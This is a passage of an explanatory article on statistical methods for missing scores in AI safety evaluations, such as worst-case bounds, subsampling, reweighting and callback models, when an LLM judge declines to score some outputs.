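The bounds are always θ apart, here 10 points. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used this idea for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the bounds were often too wide to be useful. The economist Charles Manski later revived it.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, discuss an election poll that illustrates Cochran's concern. The pollsters called more than 113,000 American voters and got answers from 1,532, or about 1.4%. Of those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, but the worst-case bounds on Trump's support run from about 1% to 99%. Safety evaluations usually lose only a few percent of their scores, so worst-case bounds are much more useful for them.

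If a pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't answer and has to give one number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds. In the 1,000-output case that is 90.5%, which can be wrong by at most 5 points, while the scored-only rate of 95% can be wrong by 9.5. They also combine this error with sampling error in a "total margin of error". For N scored outputs it is

½ √[(1 − θ)²/N + θ²]

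This gives 5.2 points for 900 scored outputs and 5.0 points for 9,000. Running more prompts barely helps, because the judge leaves a tenth of the new outputs unscored too.

Using the midpoint means treating overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A developer deciding whether to release a model should worry more about overstating its safety, so the lower bound is usually the better figure. Here, the model meets an 85% threshold on these prompts and misses a 96% threshold whatever the missing scores are. Whether it meets a 90% threshold depends on those scores.

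Testers can sometimes narrow the range using what they know about the unscored replies. If 50 of the 100 unscored replies are plain refusals by the target model, those 50 pass under the usual scoring rules, and the range shrinks to 90.5–95.5%.

For a comparison, the smallest possible lead is the first model's lower bound minus the second model's upper bound. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, use the same calculation for experiments that compare two groups. Suppose two rivals also have 100 unscored outputs each:

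| | Passes among 900 scored outputs | Worst-case bounds | First model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 855 | 85.5% to 95.5% | – |
| Rival X | 720 | 72% to 82% | 3.5 to 23.5 points |
| Rival Y | 810 | 81% to 91% | −5.5 to 14.5 points |

The first model beats rival X whatever the missing scores are, but it could be better or worse than rival Y. When two models have the same unscored rate θ, their bounds overlap unless their scored-only pass rates differ by more than θ/(1 − θ), which is 11.1 points at an unscored rate of 10% and about 2 points at 2%. With a gap of 1.67 points, like the one between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the missing scores could reverse the ranking unless the judge left less than about 1.6% of each model's outputs unscored.

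Missing scores can distort a comparison between two models even when the same prompts are unscored for both, because one model could have failed all of those prompts and the other passed them.

### Tipping points

When the bounds can't settle a decision, testers can work out how bad the missing outputs would have to be to change it. For a release threshold T, the tipping point is

(T × total outputs − known passes) / unscored outputs

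With a 90% threshold, this is (900 − 855)/100, or 45%, so the model meets the threshold if at least 45 of the 100 unscored outputs would have passed. The scored outputs passed 95% of the time, so the model would miss the threshold only if the unscored outputs passed less than half as often.

Whether that is reassuring depends on why the scores are missing. A pass rate below 45% among the unscored outputs would be very surprising if a random network fault caused the gaps, but not if the judge declines replies that contain working instructions. Rates on both sides of 45% do occur. All of the English outputs that Dahir's judge declined were refusals, but few of the Somali ones were.

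If the threshold were 95%, the tipping point would also be 95%, and the developer would have no margin at all.

When two models are compared, the tipping point is a difference between the numbers of their unscored outputs that would have passed. Rival Y overtakes the first model only if at least 46 more of its unscored outputs would have passed than of the first model's. Temkit's two extreme ways of filling in AMEL's unreadable responses give the ends of a range of possible results, and a tipping point would show where in that range the conclusion changes.

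### Scoring a random subsample by hand

Suppose the testers draw 40 of the 100 unscored outputs at random and ask people to score them, and 24 pass. That is 60%, so about 60 of the 100 would have passed, and the estimated pass rate is (855 + 60)/1,000, or 91.5%. If p is the pass rate in the subsample, the general formula is

P̂ = (1 − θ)q + θp

The 855 passes are known, so for these 1,000 outputs all the uncertainty comes from p. When testers draw 40 of 100 outputs without replacement, the estimated variance of p is

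(1 − 40/100) × p(1 − p)/(40 − 1) = 0.6 × 0.24/39 = 0.0037

The square root is 0.061, so the standard error for the unscored group is 6.1 points. That group is a tenth of the whole set, so the standard error of the overall pass rate is 0.61 points. The 95% interval is about 90.3% to 92.7%, while the worst-case bounds are ten points apart.

The follow-up works well because even a large error in the unscored group's pass rate causes only a small error in the overall rate. Forty readings leave the group's own rate uncertain by 12 points either way, which is too imprecise to publish by itself, but even ten would estimate the overall rate to within roughly 3 points. The number of missing scores hardly affects this precision. If 10,000 of 100,000 outputs were unscored, reading 200 of them would estimate the overall rate to within about 0.7 points.

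If the 1,000 prompts are a sample from a wider range of requests, ordinary sampling error adds to the error from missing scores. *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2009) gives a variance formula that includes both. Here the standard error rises to 1.07 points. It would have been 0.88 with a complete set of scores, so the missing scores now add only 0.19 points.

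The method comes from a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz, republished in part as *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (2004). They proposed mailing questionnaires to everyone and then interviewing a random subsample of the people who didn't reply. Statistical agencies still do this. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

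The sample has to be random. If reviewers read the shortest 40 outputs, or the 40 they find least upsetting, the estimate applies only to outputs like those.

Reviewers may also skip some of the outputs they draw. Coppock and colleagues handle this by applying worst-case bounds to the follow-up alone. Suppose reviewers score 36 of the 40 and pass 22. The pass rate in the subsample is then between 22/40 and 26/40, which puts the overall estimate between 91.0% and 92.0%, before sampling error. The range is one percentage point wide because the four skipped outputs represent a tenth of the unscored outputs, which are themselves a tenth of the set.

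Coppock and colleagues tried this on an experiment about news articles, where 536 of 1,980 people didn't complete a second survey. The worst-case bounds for the effect on an outcome scored from 0 to 6 were −1.54 and 1.71. They then offered 100 of the missing people four dollars instead of one, and 72 responded. The bounds narrowed to −0.34 and 0.57, which still included zero but ruled out a large effect.

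The main assumption is that an output would get the same score in either round, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. It fails if the human reviewers are stricter than the judge, because the estimate then mixes two standards. Using the same judge again isn't a solution, since it will probably fail on the same outputs. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022), a study of medical records, concludes that the approach is easiest to justify when the second method differs from the first. Testers can check whether the standards differ by also giving the reviewers some outputs that the judge scored, mixed in with the rest and unlabeled.

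### Reweighting by stratum

Reweighting needs no new scores. It averages the scored pass rates of the strata, using each stratum's share of all outputs:

P̂ = Σ W_h q_h

Suppose the 1,000 outputs divide like this:

| | Outputs | Scored | Passed | Scored-only rate | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 200 | 120 | 102 | 85.0% | 51.0% to 91.0% |
| Everything else | 800 | 780 | 753 | 96.5% | 94.1% to 96.6% |

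The reweighted estimate is 0.2 × 85.0% + 0.8 × 96.5%, or 94.2%. Each scored weapons output counts as 1.67 outputs. Reweighting removes the composition bias that made the scored-only rate about 0.8 percentage points too high.

Reweighting does not correct bias within a stratum, because it assumes that the 80 unscored weapons replies would have passed at the same 85% rate as the scored ones. If the hand-scored estimate of 91.5% is right, the reweighted figure is still 2.7 points too high. *rhg_strata*, the manual page for a survey-weighting function, states the general assumption that every unit in a group has the same chance of responding and that scores are missing at random within the group.

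Dominitz and Manski point out that pollsters have long known about this limit and mostly weight their data anyway. They also cite a 1998 result by Horowitz and Manski that weighting can make the bias worse when nobody knows why people didn't respond.

The formula fails when a stratum has no scores, as with the two prompts that Claude refused to mark for Menezes and colleagues. Testers can merge the empty stratum with a similar one, but they must then assume that the two have the same pass rate. They can instead apply worst-case bounds to the empty stratum and reweight the others.

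Greenshtein and Ritov (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function*, offer a third option for surveys with many small strata. Their method estimates how response rates and outcomes vary together across all the strata, then uses that pattern to estimate outcomes in strata with no responses. If strata with few responses tend to have high unemployment, for example, it assigns high unemployment to strata with no responses. When several patterns fit the data equally well, they suggest an interval that covers the estimates from all of them. A safety evaluation with five or ten harm categories has too few strata for this method, but one with hundreds of prompts and several replies to each might have enough, treating each prompt as a stratum.

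### Retrying the judge

Survey firms that call people repeatedly can use the number of calls each person took to learn about those who never answered. If people who answered on the third call earn more than those who answered on the first, those who never answered may earn more still. Callback models use this pattern to estimate the missing answers, and testers could apply them to a judge that sometimes returns a score on a second attempt.

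Suppose the developer reached 855 passes and 45 failures in two rounds:

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 657 | 198 | 855 |
| Failures | 30 | 15 | 45 |

This model assumes that the judge's chance of scoring a reply depends on whether the reply is safe, but is the same on each attempt. The second round brought in 30% as many passes as the first, so the judge must score about 70% of the safe replies it sees each time. The figure for unsafe replies is 50%. After two attempts, 9% of safe replies and 25% of unsafe ones should remain unscored. That implies about 940 safe replies and 60 unsafe ones in total, for a pass rate of 94%. The model also predicts about 100 unscored outputs, 85 safe and 15 unsafe, which matches the actual number. If it had predicted only 50, the developer would know that the judge would never score some replies.

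Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A semiparametric two-sample homogeneity test with nonignorable nonresponse using callback data*, use a more flexible version to compare incomes in two populations. The log odds of a response at attempt k, from someone with outcome y who hasn't yet responded, are

α_k + βy

In the general form, several functions of the outcome can replace y. The α term lets later attempts be easier or harder than earlier ones. The β term lets the outcome affect the chance of a response, so the scores don't have to be missing at random. But β must be the same at every attempt, an assumption that survey researchers call the continuum of resistance. This assumption would fail if a network fault caused most of the missing scores in the first round and the judge's refusals over content caused most of those in the second.

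Greenshtein and Ritov's callback model instead gives each person their own chance of responding, which may be correlated with their chance of being unemployed. It still assumes that people don't avoid the survey *because* they are unemployed. The equivalent assumption for a judge is that it may refuse certain prompts, including ones that tend to produce unsafe replies, but doesn't refuse a reply because of that reply's content.

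Neither model works if the judge is deterministic, because retries then recover no missing scores and there is no pattern to learn from. For example, DeShong and colleagues' reruns at temperature 0 were missing the same scores. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, was still missing about 3.3% of verdicts after two rounds of retries. It traces such failures to very long outputs that came close to some judges' length limits, and retrying doesn't shorten those outputs.

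Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a deterministic judge. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 of 25 judges at temperature 0, and a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts ranged from 63% to 100% depending on the judge and the task. Those figures measure the consistency of verdicts, not refusals, so the practical check is to rerun 20 or 30 of the unscored outputs and see if any receive scores.

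### What JudgeSense did with refusals

*JudgeSense* measures whether a judge changes its verdict when testers reword the instructions. Each of its 880 items has two instructions that ask for the same decision in different words. Refusals were a problem on one of its four tasks, in which judges choose between two passages about Covid-19. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time on that task and Claude Opus 5.1%, while the other 23 judges never refused.

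Bellibatlu and colleagues separate refusals from malformed output, meaning attempted answers that the software can't read as verdicts. Of Sonnet's 1,000 responses, 583 were verdicts, 249 were refusals and 168 were malformed. Counting refusals as malformed would put Sonnet's format failure rate at 41.7%. The true rate, which excludes refusals, is 22.4%.

They count a malformed response as a disagreement between the two wordings, because the judge did answer. They leave out refusals because a judge that refuses hasn't given two conflicting verdicts. Treating "refused" as a third verdict would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent.

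They also track how often a judge refuses under both wordings and how often under only one. We can work this out for Sonnet from the published counts. The 1,000 responses form 500 pairs, and refusals left 130 of those pairs without a comparison. Sonnet refused 249 times across the 130 pairs, so it must have refused both wordings in 119 of them and only one in the other 11. Rewording the instructions therefore rarely changed whether Sonnet answered. Rephrasing the request would have recovered at most 11 of the 130 refused items, fewer than one in ten.

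Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the three Claude judges on only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. No judge's result moved by more than 0.8 percentage points, so differences in which items each judge answered don't explain the differences between the judges.

Bellibatlu and colleagues don't think this solves the problem. The experiment varies the wording, which can affect whether the judge answers. Keeping only answered items therefore selects on something the experiment may have caused, which statisticians call conditioning on a post-treatment variable. If a new wording made a judge refuse exactly the items where its verdict would have flipped, dropping the refusals would make the judge look stable. They therefore also publish worst-case bounds, which show that Sonnet kept its verdict in between 48.6% and 74.6% of pairs. They prefer this wide range to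 a single figure that depends on an assumption nobody can check.

The same problem can affect a comparison of target models on the prompts that have scores for both. Suppose two models answer 100 prompts, the first fails 10 and the second fails a different 20. The judge declines to score 5 of the first model's failures and 16 of the second's. That leaves 79 prompts with both scores, on which the first model has 5 failures and the second has 4. The pass rates are 93.7% and 94.9%, so the second model ranks higher on the same set of prompts, even though it failed twice as many of the original 100. Restricting the comparison to prompts with both scores keeps it fair only if the judge's refusals depend on the request and not on the reply.

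### Using a second judge

A second judge, ideally from a different developer, may be able to score the outputs that the first one left unscored. Suppose it scores all 100 of them and passes 73. If we accept its scores as correct, the overall pass rate is 92.8%.

But the second judge makes mistakes too. Let TPR be the share of unsafe replies that it flags as unsafe, and FPR the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The corrected failure rate is

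(share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge catches 60% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, its 27 flags imply a failure rate of (0.27 − 0.05)/0.55 = 0.40, or 40 real failures. The overall pass rate estimate drops to 91.5%.

People have to label some outputs to measure these error rates. Those outputs should come from the unscored group, because the second judge may be less accurate there than on other outputs. The 40 hand-scored outputs could be used, but only 16 of them failed, which gives a very rough TPR. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the resulting noise by estimating the failure rate and both error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges that the human labels support. This adds a little bias, but it cut the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with separate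 error rates for replies on which the judge was more or less confident.

If testers know only the judge's minimum accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, they can still calculate a range for the pass rate. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does this without assuming that judges make independent mistakes. If the second judge catches at least 60% of unsafe replies and correctly passes at least 95% of safe ones, its 27 flags imply between 23 and 45 failures, and the overall pass rate is between 91.0% and 93.2%. The same correction applies to the first judge's 900 scores, which are treated as correct in every other estimate in this section.

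A second judge is hardly worth using for 100 missing scores, since a person could read all the unscored outputs in a day. It makes more sense when thousands of scores are missing, with people checking a random subsample.

### A short procedure

1. **Plan.** Before scoring, choose the harm categories, the release threshold, the number of retries and the estimate to publish. Shuffle the outputs.
2. **Count.** Record passes, failures and unscored outputs for each model and category. For each unscored output, note the prompt and the reason.
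3. **Test.** Check whether unscored rates differ across categories and models, keeping related prompts together. Use the result to find faults in the judge and decide where to read first. A high P-value isn't a reason to skip the next step.
4. **Bound.** Calculate the worst-case bounds and the tipping point. If the bounds fall entirely on one side of the threshold, or don't overlap with the rival model's, the missing scores can't change the answer and the testers can stop here.
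5. **Rescore.** Retry a small batch, and retry the rest only if some scores come back. Then draw a random sample from what is still missing in each category and have people score it, along with some outputs that the judge already scored. Weight each category's result by its number of missing outputs.
6. **Publish.** Give the estimate and its interval next to the worst-case bounds and the raw counts. If nobody could rescore anything, report the bounds and label any reweighted figure with its assumption.
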